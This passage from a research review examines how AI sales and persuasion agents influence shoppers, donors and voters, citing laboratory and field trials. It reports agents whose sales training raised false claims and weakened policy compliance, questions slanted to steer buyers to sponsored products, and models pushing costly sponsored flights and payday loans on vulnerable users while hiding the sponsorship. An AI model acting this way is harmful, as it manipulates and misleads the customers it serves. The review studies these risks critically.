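One of these customers is a courier who worries that the warranty won't cover repairs out of town. He starts with a willingness of 0.51, trust of 0.57 and patience of 0.70. If the agent ignores his question and asks for the WeChat contact, his scores fall to 0.47, 0.53 and 0.67, and he repeats the question. If the agent then answers it and offers terms he can check, they rise to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The agent never sees these numbers, so it has to work out from the courier's words that the first approach failed.

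The larger of two trained agents persuaded 89.6% of customers in at least one of three calls, compared with 62.8% for a version that had only imitated real calls. Judging from the published figures, they succeeded in about 59% and 30% of individual calls. An agent trained against a simulated customer that never changed reached 84.6% at best. Wang and colleagues argue that such agents partly learn the quirks of one customer. They found a clear case in a separate bargaining game, where one agent closed 89.7% of deals with its training partner but only 59.6% with an unfamiliar one.

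However, the smaller agent that had only imitated calls and the fully trained one raised customers' willingness by almost the same amount on average, 0.334 and 0.338, but their success rates were 4.8% and 53.4%. Training made the agent far better at getting a yes, although its customers became no more interested in the car than those of the imitation-only agent. Training also raised the rate of false claims, from 10.3% to 28.6% for the smaller agent and from 2.5% to 8.5% for the larger one.

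The willingness score is only a rough stand-in for a preference, because checkable evidence also raises it by changing beliefs. The scores also reflect what the designers assumed about customers, and adding a contact is a much smaller step than buying a car.

An agent can also adapt to the user's apparent personality. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, built an agent that asks for donations to the charity Save the Children. After each exchange, it estimates the donor's personality as a list of 81 numbers and picks one of 27 tactics, such as an appeal to logic or praise for the donor. Its reward is higher when the donor agrees to give and when the donation is larger, and lower if the donor backs out.

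Zeng and colleagues ran the agent with and without the personality estimates, and it generally earned more reward with them. This comes close to comparing an agent that adapts with one that doesn't, but language models played the donors and other models predicted the rewards. In conversations between real people, those predictions explained about 15% of the variation in donations and 1.5% of the variation in agreement, so an agent with higher predicted rewards would not necessarily raise more money.

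Some sales agents are trained to read a customer but not to learn from how she reacts. *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes one for motor insurance that chooses at each turn which specialist models to consult, including one for the customer's intent and one for her mood. During training, the customer's next line stayed the same whatever the agent had just written.

### Conversation against a fixed message

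The largest experiments with real people concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults rate political statements before and after talking with a language model that tried to persuade them. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead.

Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a short message that took no account of the reader, which made them 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. The message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Adaptation may not explain all of the remaining third, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and gave people much more to read.

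Personalisation added very little. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. But the models without this information could still read what people wrote during the conversation, so the result shows only that advance knowledge adds little once an agent is already talking to someone. It doesn't measure how much the agent gains from the person's replies. Neither does the everyday-advice experiment by Shen and colleagues, which found a similar null result for profiles.

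Another test was closer to the adaptation loop. The researchers trained a model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn the agent drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This added 2.32 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. But the replies selected for the open models also contained more factual claims, and agents that made more claims were more persuasive across the experiments, so the selection may have favoured replies that would persuade almost anyone.

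The comparison of tactics also gives little support to the idea that persuasion depends on listening. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Deep canvassing, which relies on drawing out the other person's experiences, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

### Persuasion at human speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text while leaving adaptation in place. Language models and people competed to change participants' views on British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The models won, and 43 of the debaters remained 4.1 points behind even after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

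The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6 points). The limit reduced the AI's effect of about 14 points by 4.2 points.

That loss is larger than the advantage that conversation had over a short message in the 2025 experiments. The models differed and the limit also slowed the AI down, so we can't just subtract one figure from the other. Still, extra text could plausibly account for the whole advantage of conversation, in which case adaptation may have contributed little.

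The same result is also consistent with adaptation having an effect. The limited AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 but still moved people by nearly 10 points, perhaps because it chose claims that suited the person. An agent that makes 37 claims may not need to choose as carefully, because at least one will probably matter to the person anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more, but their data can't distinguish it from the other possible reasons.

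Participants were also bad at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had made things up. The simulated car buyers lose trust as soon as an agent invents a "lowest price", so they may be harder to mislead than real buyers.

In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so its advantage again combines the effects of the choice of argument, the amount of text and any adaptation.

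In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. The AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Donors received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the AI or the canvassers. Any increase in how much people cared about the charity because of the conversation had apparently faded, along with any new beliefs about what a donation does.

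### From politics and charity to shopping

The finding that a lot of relevant information persuades people probably also applies to shopping, at least for purchases that people research. A shopper comparing mattresses wants facts and can't easily check them all. But participants in the political experiments were paid to take part, and the 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas someone buying a T-shirt may close the window after the second long message. Noticing that a shopper is losing patience could therefore help a sales agent more than it would help a chatbot in an experiment.

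The finding that tailoring adds little is less likely to carry over to sales. The arguments for a policy are much the same whoever hears them, but whether a shirt is a good buy depends on whether the shopper wants it for the gym or the office. A sales agent can therefore learn more from a user's replies than a political agent can. It can also use those replies to choose which products to show, while the charity experiment had only one cause.

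Donating is closer to shopping than politics is, because people gave up money, but the sum was at most a pound, which they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they did not test experienced salespeople, who may do better than canvassers, or persuaders whom people already know and trust. The donation result is therefore good evidence that a conversation can change what people do with small amounts of money, but weak evidence about how an AI would compare with a good shop assistant.

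### Steering through questions

An agent needs to ask questions to adapt, and it can steer a shopper just by choosing which ones to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, each scored from 0 to 10 on three features. Pair B is sponsored. The table shows the scores and how much two shoppers care about each feature. Li doesn't name the first feature, so "sound quality" is only a label here.

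| Feature | Pair A | Pair B (sponsored) | First shopper's weight | Second shopper's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality | 9 | 4 | 68% | 22% |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 | 22% | 68% |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 | 10% | 10% |

The agent asks which matters more, comfort or battery life, and both shoppers truthfully answer comfort. The two pairs have equal battery life and B is far more comfortable, so B looks the obvious recommendation. It suits the second shopper. For the first, A is worth 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.76, while B is worth 0.525 after a small deduction for its higher price. If the agent had asked her whether sound or comfort mattered more, she would have ended up with A.

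Nobody lied to her, and the recommendation follows from her own answer. An auditor can't tell from the transcript whether B was right for her, because both shoppers produce the same one. Under this report's definition, the agent manipulated her if it hid why it asked that question.

To test how well this works, Li had one language model ask the shopper a single question and another recommend a product without knowing who the sponsor was. A program played the shopper and answered honestly. In 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. The rate was the same when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from one product but was also told to stay helpful. It was 70% when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's.

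The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of the 40 cases, and the recommender picked it in all of them. In 8 others, the shopper couldn't afford either product. A slanted question could do harm in the other 16, and did in 12. A second recommender given the same questions and answers made identical choices. A simple statistical rule made mostly the same choices, with the same 30-point increase. The weakness therefore comes from the information the recommender receives, not from one model's reasoning.

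A language model judged 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. On a separate criterion, however, it found that none of the questions covered the trade-off between the products. So an audit can catch this kind of steering if it examines the questions as well as the recommendations. Adding one neutral question removed almost all of the harm.

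The shoppers and their preferences are invented, and all the product categories, from tents to laptops, follow one template in which each product is better on one feature and tied on a third. The agents asked harmful questions only under explicit instructions, and the milder commercial instruction had no effect, so the study gives no reason to think that agents slant their questions unprompted. A real shopper could also mention sound quality without being asked, particularly in a conversation longer than one question.

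Real shoppers might be more vulnerable in another way. The simulation's weights are fixed, so a slanted question can cause only a choice shift. But people who form their preferences while deciding may start to care more about comfort because an agent asked about it. Something like this may have happened to the Murakami reader whom the assistant asked about trying new genres.

### The same arguments with adaptation switched off

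None of these experiments kept the agent's hidden sales goal and arguments the same while varying only whether it could use real shoppers' replies. The 2025 political experiments varied both adaptation and the amount of text, the 2026 ones varied only the amount of text, and the personality study varied adaptation but had no human participants.

A suitable experiment could give two agents the same list of 20 arguments for the premium shirt. One agent would choose each argument based on the shopper's last reply. The other would follow the sequence from an earlier shopper's conversation, so that both groups read the same arguments equally often. Both agents would need to answer direct questions about sizes or delivery, because otherwise the second would seem broken and shoppers might distrust it. Two control groups would talk with neutral agents, one adaptive and one fixed.

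Suppose ratings of the premium shirt rise by 12 points with the adaptive seller and 3 with the adaptive neutral agent, so the induced shift is 9 points. With the fixed seller and the fixed neutral agent, ratings rise by 8 and 2 points, so the induced shift is 6. Adaptation then adds 3 points to the effect of the arguments alone.

To find out what kind of shift this is, the researchers would ask shoppers before and after the conversation how long each shirt will last. Choices between unfamiliar shirts would show whether shoppers had changed the weight they give each feature, as with the novels that the agent never mentioned. If adapting helps the agent find the fact that a shopper didn't know, the adaptive seller should change her beliefs more than a non-adaptive one would. The difference should appear in the weights instead if adapting helps the agent find a value she can be talked into.

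Such an experiment would need roughly 1,700 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, if ratings varied as much as they did in the everyday-advice experiment. The total, about 6,800 people, is more than six times the number in that experiment but less than a tenth of the number in the 2025 political experiments.

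## Randomised trials in working online shops

An experiment with 6,800 shoppers would be small for a large online retailer. In three published trials, shops gave randomly selected customers access to an agent and compared their purchases with those of a holdout group. These customers spent their own money on things they wanted to buy, so the stakes were higher than in the laboratory experiments. But the companies wanted to know how much an agent sells, rather than whether it changes what people want.

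### Answering questions that used to go unanswered

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments that a cross-border retail platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered pre-purchase questions about things like product features and delivery. The trial covered 44,614 customers who sent such a question about goods that the platform itself sells. About two-thirds of them reached the chatbot. The others got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable, which was normal then because the platform reserved its staff for problems after a sale.

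During the two-month trial, customers who reached the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average than those who got the message, counting the large majority who bought nothing. The share who bought something was 21.7% higher (about 7.3% versus 6.0%), while the amount spent per buyer did not differ significantly (an estimated 4.5% lower). There is therefore no sign that the chatbot talked people into more expensive goods, as the T-shirt agent tried to do. But if the extra buyers mostly bought cheap things, they could have lowered the average and hidden a shift to more expensive products among the other buyers.

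The automatic message may have annoyed people and lost sales, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. To check this, Fang and colleagues also report comparisons with human agents, and with a chatbot that passed unresolved questions to a human.

| Who answered | Compared with | Change in spending | Change in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Nobody | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Chatbot | Human agents | +3.7% (not significant) | −1.0% (not significant) |
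| Chatbot with human backup | Nobody | +25.0% | +29.0% |
| Chatbot with human backup | Human agents | +11.5% (weak evidence) | +4.8% (not significant) |

These figures imply that sales were about 12% higher with human agents than with the automatic message, which is roughly three-quarters of the chatbot's 16.3% gain. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from having anyone answer the shop's customers. The data are compatible with customers spending anywhere from 6% less to 14% more with the chatbot than with the staff.

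Customers who bought after reaching the chatbot did not seem less satisfied. Their one-year return rate for orders was 2.1% higher in relative terms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 1,008 buyers who left a rating, the share of four- and five-star ratings was 4.5% higher, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

Three of the five researchers had close ties to the platform. Kaifu Zhang was an employee, and Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan were consultants for it during the project. The other two declare no conflicts. The platform withheld the chat transcripts, citing confidentiality and privacy, so the researchers could not examine what the chatbot told people. However, they do report a case where AI failed to help the platform. When it used AI to rewrite the titles of its Google advertisements, clicks fell by about 10% and sales did not improve.

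### An assistant next to a live salesperson

In livestream shopping, a host presents products on video while viewers comment and buy. Hosts move quickly and often stress that stock is limited. Viewers return a larger share of their purchases than ordinary online shoppers do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, tested whether an assistant could help viewers whose questions the host had no time to answer. They do not name the platform, but the University of Miami (2025), where Huang works, identifies it as Alibaba. One of the researchers was an Alibaba employee.

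The trial lasted five days in February 2021, well before the current generation of language models. The assistant monitored viewers' comments, and when it recognised a common request, its icon waved and it offered to answer. Viewers could also open a private chat with it to ask about products, coupons, orders or the returns policy. The holdout group never saw the assistant.

More than 10 million people took part, and the platform gave the researchers data on a random sample of 132,199. Access to the assistant raised the number of orders by 3.00% and spending by 10.95%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for orders runs from just above zero to about 6%. Among people who bought something, the average share of items returned fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, a relative drop of 12.55%.

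The extra orders can't account for this drop. If orders rose by 3% and customers kept every one of the extra purchases, the return rate would fall only to about 3.9%. Most of the drop probably came from people who would have bought something anyway, and who either chose better or had less reason to return what they bought. One would expect this if the assistant helped people avoid mistakes. But it also told viewers about coupons, and the trial did not separate this help from the effect of discounts, which may make people more willing to keep what they buy.

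To explore how the assistant worked, Wang and colleagues showed 150 people a video of a livestream, with or without scenes of the assistant, and asked them to imagine shopping there. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the assistant felt less uncertain (3.8 against 4.4) and more inclined to buy (5.3 against 4.5), but they also found the experience more interrupted (4.0 against 2.9). The participants were rating an imagined purchase, and their lower uncertainty doesn't show that they were better informed, because a confident falsehood can also reduce uncertainty.

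### The case that the buyers were better informed

Many online purchases fail because the shopper can't find out something simple, such as whether a charger fits the sockets in her country. An agent that tells her makes a sale and helps her without changing what she wants. Several results are consistent with this explanation of the sales.

If the agents had talked people into buying things they did not want, returns should have risen and ratings should have fallen. Neither trial found this, and in the livestream trial returns fell. Even an honest agent might raise the return rate a little, because the extra customers it brings in are the hesitant ones. A steady return rate while sales grow is therefore stronger evidence against unwanted purchases than it first appears.

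The gains were also largest where people had the least information. The livestream assistant's effects were clearest for new products, which had no reviews or sales history. In another of the retail platform's experiments, AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% for products whose existing description had fewer than 50 words, and had almost no effect for the others. This suggests that the new descriptions worked by supplying missing information, since more attractive prose should have helped the other products too. Less experienced customers, who have the most to learn about what is on offer, generally gained more from the platform's AI tools.

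This is a good argument, and it probably explains much of the effect of the product descriptions and the livestream assistant. But the descriptions could not adapt to anyone, and the 2021 assistant mostly answered routine questions while the host did the selling. The argument is weaker for the chatbot, which is the closest of the three to a persuasive agent.

The chatbot's return figures are too imprecise to rule out substantial regret. About 18% of the buyers who reached the chatbot would not have bought without it, assuming that it put nobody off. If the other buyers returned goods at the usual rate, the confidence interval is consistent with these extra buyers returning theirs anywhere from half to about 1.75 times as often as usual. Fang and colleagues also point out that some dissatisfied customers may keep a product because returning it is too much trouble. A shopper who has come to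 care more about comfort would be happy to keep the premium shirt, so return rates would not reveal that change in preference.

Inexperienced customers may also be easier to persuade, so their larger gains fit either explanation. Fang and colleagues think the chatbot may have worked by both informing and persuading people, and say their data cannot separate the two.

### A company tests its own sales agent

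The third trial, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), is the largest test of an agent trained specifically to sell. Tannenbaum is the only author, and he founded and runs the company that makes the agent, Javo. He states that the study had no independent statistical review, registration or external ethics approval, but an appendix lists deviations from a "registered plan". Readers therefore have to rely on his account of what he decided before seeing the results.

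Between May and September 2026, 100 websites, including furniture shops, hotels and language schools, randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different groups. Many of the sites came through Tannenbaum's own network of clients and agencies. One group had no agent, one had Javo, and one had what Tannenbaum calls the frontier agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On 20 sites, a fourth group could chat with the site's staff.

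Javo's training makes it especially relevant to the theory of learned incentives. The company started with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and trained it to imitate sellers in 4.6 million commercial conversations. It then took pairs of seller messages sent at similar points in a conversation, one followed by progress toward a sale and the other by a stall or an exit, and trained the model to prefer the first. This training would favour messages that made people want the product more, as well as messages that answered their questions. The company also used a separate set of 34,000 examples to teach the model constraints, such as not inventing discounts or making claims that the shop's catalogue doesn't support.

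Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%) compared with no agent, across the 85 sites that take orders or bookings. Only about 8% of visitors sent Javo a message, so if the whole gain came from them, its effect on those who chatted must have been large. Among visitors who chatted, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with the frontier agent. This comparison is a strong one because both agents used the same chat window, greeting, product data and filters, and visitors decided whether to start chatting before either model had written anything. The frontier agent even received extra instructions from a professional sales trainer.

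Returns and complaints stayed within limits that Tannenbaum says he set in advance. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without an agent, and the limit was a rise of half a percentage point. Visitors made 0.18 complaints per 1,000 with Javo and 0.20 without an agent. Auditors who did not know which agent they were reading found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the frontier agent's. Pressure tactics such as false scarcity were even rarer.

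These limits would catch an agent that lied or pestered people, but not one that used accurate, polite messages to make a shopper care more about comfort and less about price.

The transcripts include two differences that may explain why Javo sold more. Javo resolved a customer's objection in 60% of its conversations, compared with 39% for the frontier agent. The coders counted an objection as resolved if the agent responded with evidence from the catalogue and the customer later seemed less concerned, so the coding doesn't distinguish customers who learned something about the product from customers who came to care less about its price. Javo also asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the frontier agent, but asking more questions gives an agent more opportunities to steer customers as well as to help them.

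### Selling better by following fewer rules

Before the trial on live websites, Tannenbaum tested several versions of the model on benchmarks. SalesLLM and SmartSalesBench measure how well an agent sells to simulated customers. The retail part of τ-bench measures how reliably it completes customer service tasks while following a shop's policies.

| Version | SalesLLM (0 to 10) | SmartSalesBench | Policy tasks passed |
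|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before sales training | 5.73 | 0.57 | 65% |
| Imitation of sellers only | 6.51 | 0.70 | 70% |
| Full training without the constraint examples | 7.13 | 0.81 | 58% |
| Javo, with the constraint examples | 7.01 | 0.79 | 73% |

Without the constraint examples, the model scored slightly higher on both sales tests, but its pass rate on policy tasks fell by 15 percentage points. It did worse on these tasks than the original model, which had received no sales training. An operator that used sales scores to choose between the versions trained with and without these examples would pick the one that is worse at following the operator's rules.

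The difference in sales scores could be chance, since the 95% interval for Javo's SalesLLM score runs from 6.87 to 7.15. The gap in policy-following is much larger, which suggests that training on progress toward a sale can weaken other good behaviour unless the training also protects it. However, Tannenbaum does not say whether the imitation-only version saw the constraint examples, so it is unclear which stage of training caused the gap. He also did not test the unconstrained version on real customers, which would have shown whether it sold more in practice and whether they regretted their purchases. The constraints cover matters like discounts and product claims, so even the constrained version was not trained to avoid changing what customers want.

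### Two numbers that do not fit

The trial also compared Javo with human staff, using a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new option is worse than the existing one by more than an acceptable margin. The trial plan allowed conversion to be up to 10% lower than with human staff, but the results use a margin of 7%. The measured difference was +0.5%, with an interval from −5.0% to +6.0%, so Javo meets both margins. The stricter margin didn't help the company, which makes a careless error more likely than a deliberate change. But researchers are supposed to fix the margin beforehand, and the paper's list of deviations does not mention that it changed. Without a public registration, nobody can check which number came first or whether anything else changed.

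The second problem concerns the headline result. Javo reportedly raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% over no agent and by 16.9% over the frontier agent. If a site earns 100 euros from a given number of visitors without an agent, it would earn 110 euros with Javo and 110 / 1.169 = 94.1 euros with the frontier agent. The two results therefore imply that the frontier agent lowered revenue by about 6% compared with no agent.

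This is possible, because a chat window can distract people and a candid assistant might put them off a product. But Javo had the same window and greeting as the frontier agent, and the retail platform's chatbot raised sales even though Fang and colleagues describe no special sales training for it. Tannenbaum reports no direct comparison between the frontier agent and no agent, although the trial collected the data for one. He had expected revenue per visitor to be 1% to 4% higher with Javo than with the frontier agent.

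The calculation is valid only if both results come from comparable sets of sites, and this is hard to confirm. The revenue results should leave out the 15 sites that only collect enquiries or enrolments, but the visitor numbers reported with those results match the totals for all 100 sites. The intervals around both results are also wide enough that the frontier agent may have made almost no difference. Until someone explains why this general-purpose agent did so badly, the 16.9% is a poor guide to what Javo's training adds. The 10.0% does not depend on the frontier agent, but it comes from the same unregistered study.

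### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Both agents in the Javo trial introduced themselves as AI. Earlier evidence suggested that this would reduce sales. According to Tannenbaum's summary, Luo et al. (2019) ran a field experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient human workers. When the chatbot said before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

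On the sites with live staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Customers may have become used to chatbots since 2019, or they may care less about who advises them on a sofa than on a loan. The trial had no group in which Javo hid its identity, so it can't show how many sales were lost because of the disclosure. People were also more willing to start a chat with Javo than with the staff, so the two groups of customers may have differed from the start.

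Customers can know that an adviser is a machine without knowing what its owner wants it to sell. In the eBook experiment, even labelling the sponsored books did little to weaken the agent's influence.

### What the shops did not record

People who use a shopping assistant are often keener to buy than people who ignore it. In the livestream trial, viewers who opened the assistant unprompted placed about 50% more orders than the holdout group, while those who had access but never used it placed about 8% fewer. A shop that compared users with non-users would therefore greatly overestimate the assistant's effect. Wang and colleagues instead compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, and found a gain of 3%.

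Random assignment therefore gives good evidence, strongest in the first two trials, that the agents caused sales in a particular shop during a particular period. Some customers might otherwise have bought the same thing a month later or from a competitor, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether people had only bought sooner.

All three trials compared an agent with no agent, and none compared an agent told to sell with an otherwise identical one told to be neutral. The measured effects therefore include everything a neutral assistant would also have achieved, such as by telling people which charger fits. Laboratory experiments that varied the agent's goal can isolate the effect of telling it to sell.

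None of the trials recorded what customers wanted before and after the conversation, and we can't tell from a sale alone why someone bought. Fang and colleagues had data on purchases, returns and ratings, and Wang and colleagues had data on clicks, orders and returns. Tannenbaum had transcripts and a satisfaction survey from the end of the chat, but no measure of how much customers cared about price, comfort or durability when they arrived. The 10% rise in revenue could have come entirely from people who found what they were already looking for, or partly from people who left wanting something else.

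## What is known about the assistants people use

ChatGPT carried no advertising until February 9, 2026, when OpenAI began testing ads with adults in the United States. By October, the company was expanding them to a total of 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan to test ads with an earlier warning by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy.

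OpenAI states on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. People on the Free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, may see a labelled ad below a response. ChatGPT has no access to the ad unless the user shares it and asks about it.

This separation works in only one direction, because the ad system uses the current conversation to pick an ad. If a user leaves personalisation on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of that user. A shopper who asks for a cheap T-shirt could therefore see an ad for a premium one below an answer that the brand did not influence. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the ad is more like a targeted banner ad than like the agents in the experiments, because it cannot respond to the shopper's objections.

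OpenAI has become more explicit about the role of money in choosing ads. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it originally said it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat. Its help page now lists advertisers' bids as well as relevance. Qiu and Mei describe the system as a relevance-weighted second-price auction, in which a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid and the price depends on the runner-up.

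Even if ads were kept completely separate from answers, one of the incentives from the theory would remain. An answer that moves a conversation from painting a kitchen to what to wear creates a chance to show a clothing ad. A model could learn to do this if the company rewarded it in training for conversations that earned more from ads. OpenAI says that it optimises answers for helpfulness and not for the time people spend using ChatGPT, and there is no public evidence that it trains ChatGPT on ad income.

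Other companies draw the line in different places. The table follows Qiu and Mei's classification of what companies had publicly documented by May 2026.

| Assistant | Commercial content | Stated or documented limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below responses on two plans | Ads do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the response, chosen using the whole session | An "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
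| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries within the overview | Google's existing auctions choose the ads |
| Meta AI | Help with finding products | Chats may personalise ads across Meta's platforms, but Meta discloses no paid placement within the chat |
| Perplexity | Product listings and purchases | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | No ads, no advertiser influence and no unsolicited product placements |

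AI Overviews are the summaries that Google generates for many searches. Google began putting ads in them on desktop computers in May 2025 and had expanded to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). An ad inside the summary is harder to distinguish from the answer than an ad below it, even when it is labeled. Qiu and Mei found no documented system in which advertisers openly bid to change the generated text itself. Researchers have designed several auctions of this kind, but the large companies have not announced any.

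### Sponsors that join the conversation

In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a format much closer to the subject of the experiments. OpenAI says they "let people start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent after clicking an ad" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). The click opens a branded chat inside ChatGPT instead of the advertiser's website. The furniture retailer Wayfair confirmed to Digiday that it was taking part at limited scale, with guardrails for product accuracy and transparency (*OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*). Google had already announced its own business agents (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type*).

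OpenAI promises that ChatGPT's answers are independent, but a sponsored agent represents the business. It can ask a shopper what she needs and change its pitch when she objects. OpenAI says that an advertiser sees only the messages a person sends to it directly, but an agent can use those messages to adapt to her. Any steering is probably overt because the user has clicked on an ad, though a label did little to protect the eBook readers. A user who moves from ChatGPT to the brand's agent without leaving the app might also extend some of her trust in ChatGPT to that agent, but nobody has published a test of this.

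Amazon allowed its assistant, Rufus, to take part in advertising earlier. In 2024, it told advertisers that their ads might appear in Rufus, and that Rufus might generate accompanying text based on the conversation. The ads below ChatGPT's answers are the advertiser's own material, but Rufus may write part of the pitch. Rufus's text could be a harmless note that a shirt is cotton, or it could resemble the tailored book descriptions that Salvi and colleagues found in the persuasion arms of their study.

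In late 2024, Perplexity, an AI search company, began including sponsored questions among the follow-up questions it suggested to users. It said its own system would write the answers without the sponsor's involvement. Even when the answer is impartial, the choice of question can steer a shopper, as in Li's headphone example. Perplexity has reportedly withdrawn the sponsored questions.

### Telling 23 models about a sponsor

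In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested what language models do when their instructions contain a conflict of interest. They asked 23 models to act as the assistant on a flight-booking website and to prioritise three sponsoring airlines. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai that day. The model had to suggest either a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or a broadly similar unsponsored one costing $500 to $699.

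Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but the midpoints of their price ranges differ by a factor of about 2.25, so the typical customer would have paid more than twice as much.

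The researchers worded the instruction as a request, so a model could favour the customer without disobeying an order. Two other wordings produced similar results. Stating the airline's commission, which ranged from 1% to 20% of the fare, had a less consistent effect than changing how much money the customer had. This suggests that most models were not calculating the company's profit. They seem to have treated favouring the sponsor as something the operator wanted, and given that varying weight.

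An explicit instruction to act only in the customer's interest made many models suggest the cheaper flight more often, but it often didn't eliminate the sponsored suggestions. Even with this instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often suggested the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials. The paper doesn't explain this odd result, but it shows that operators can't assume an instruction to put customers first will work.

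In a second test, the customer had already chosen the unsponsored airline and asked to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. A booking site could add its own label, but a site that relied on the model to disclose the sponsor would often mislead its customers.

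### Payday loans and apparent income

The most worrying results come from a test in which Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two payday lenders "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Payday lenders offer short-term loans at very high interest, which can trap borrowers in debt. The users asked for help because they were short on rent, couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother, or had gambled away their savings.

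Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its replies. The other nine models did so in at least 60% of theirs, including 71% for GPT-5.1. The instruction left the decision to the model, so a model could have treated the loans as harmful, never mentioned them, and still followed the instruction. In a similar test with maths homework, GPT-5.1 never recommended the sponsored study services. Since it doesn't promote every sponsor it is told about, its suggestions of the lenders are harder to excuse as simply following instructions.

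A customer's apparent income also affected which flight models suggested. On average, models suggested the expensive flight to 64.1% of customers with high-status jobs, such as neurosurgeons and executives, and to 48.6% of customers such as fast-food workers and single parents. Reasoning before answering raised the rate for the first group by 17.5 percentage points and did not clearly change it for the second.

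Income may not explain the whole gap. The researchers gave the poorer customers urgent reasons to travel, such as a relative whose care had fallen through, while the richer ones were going to a concert, a retreat or a holiday. A model might look harder for a cheap flight for someone in trouble, whatever their job. In a follow-up that explicitly stated customers' wealth, most models suggested the sponsored flight less when the extra cost was larger relative to that wealth, which supports an effect of money. Even so, models suggested it 31.5% of the time on average to customers who could afford neither flight.

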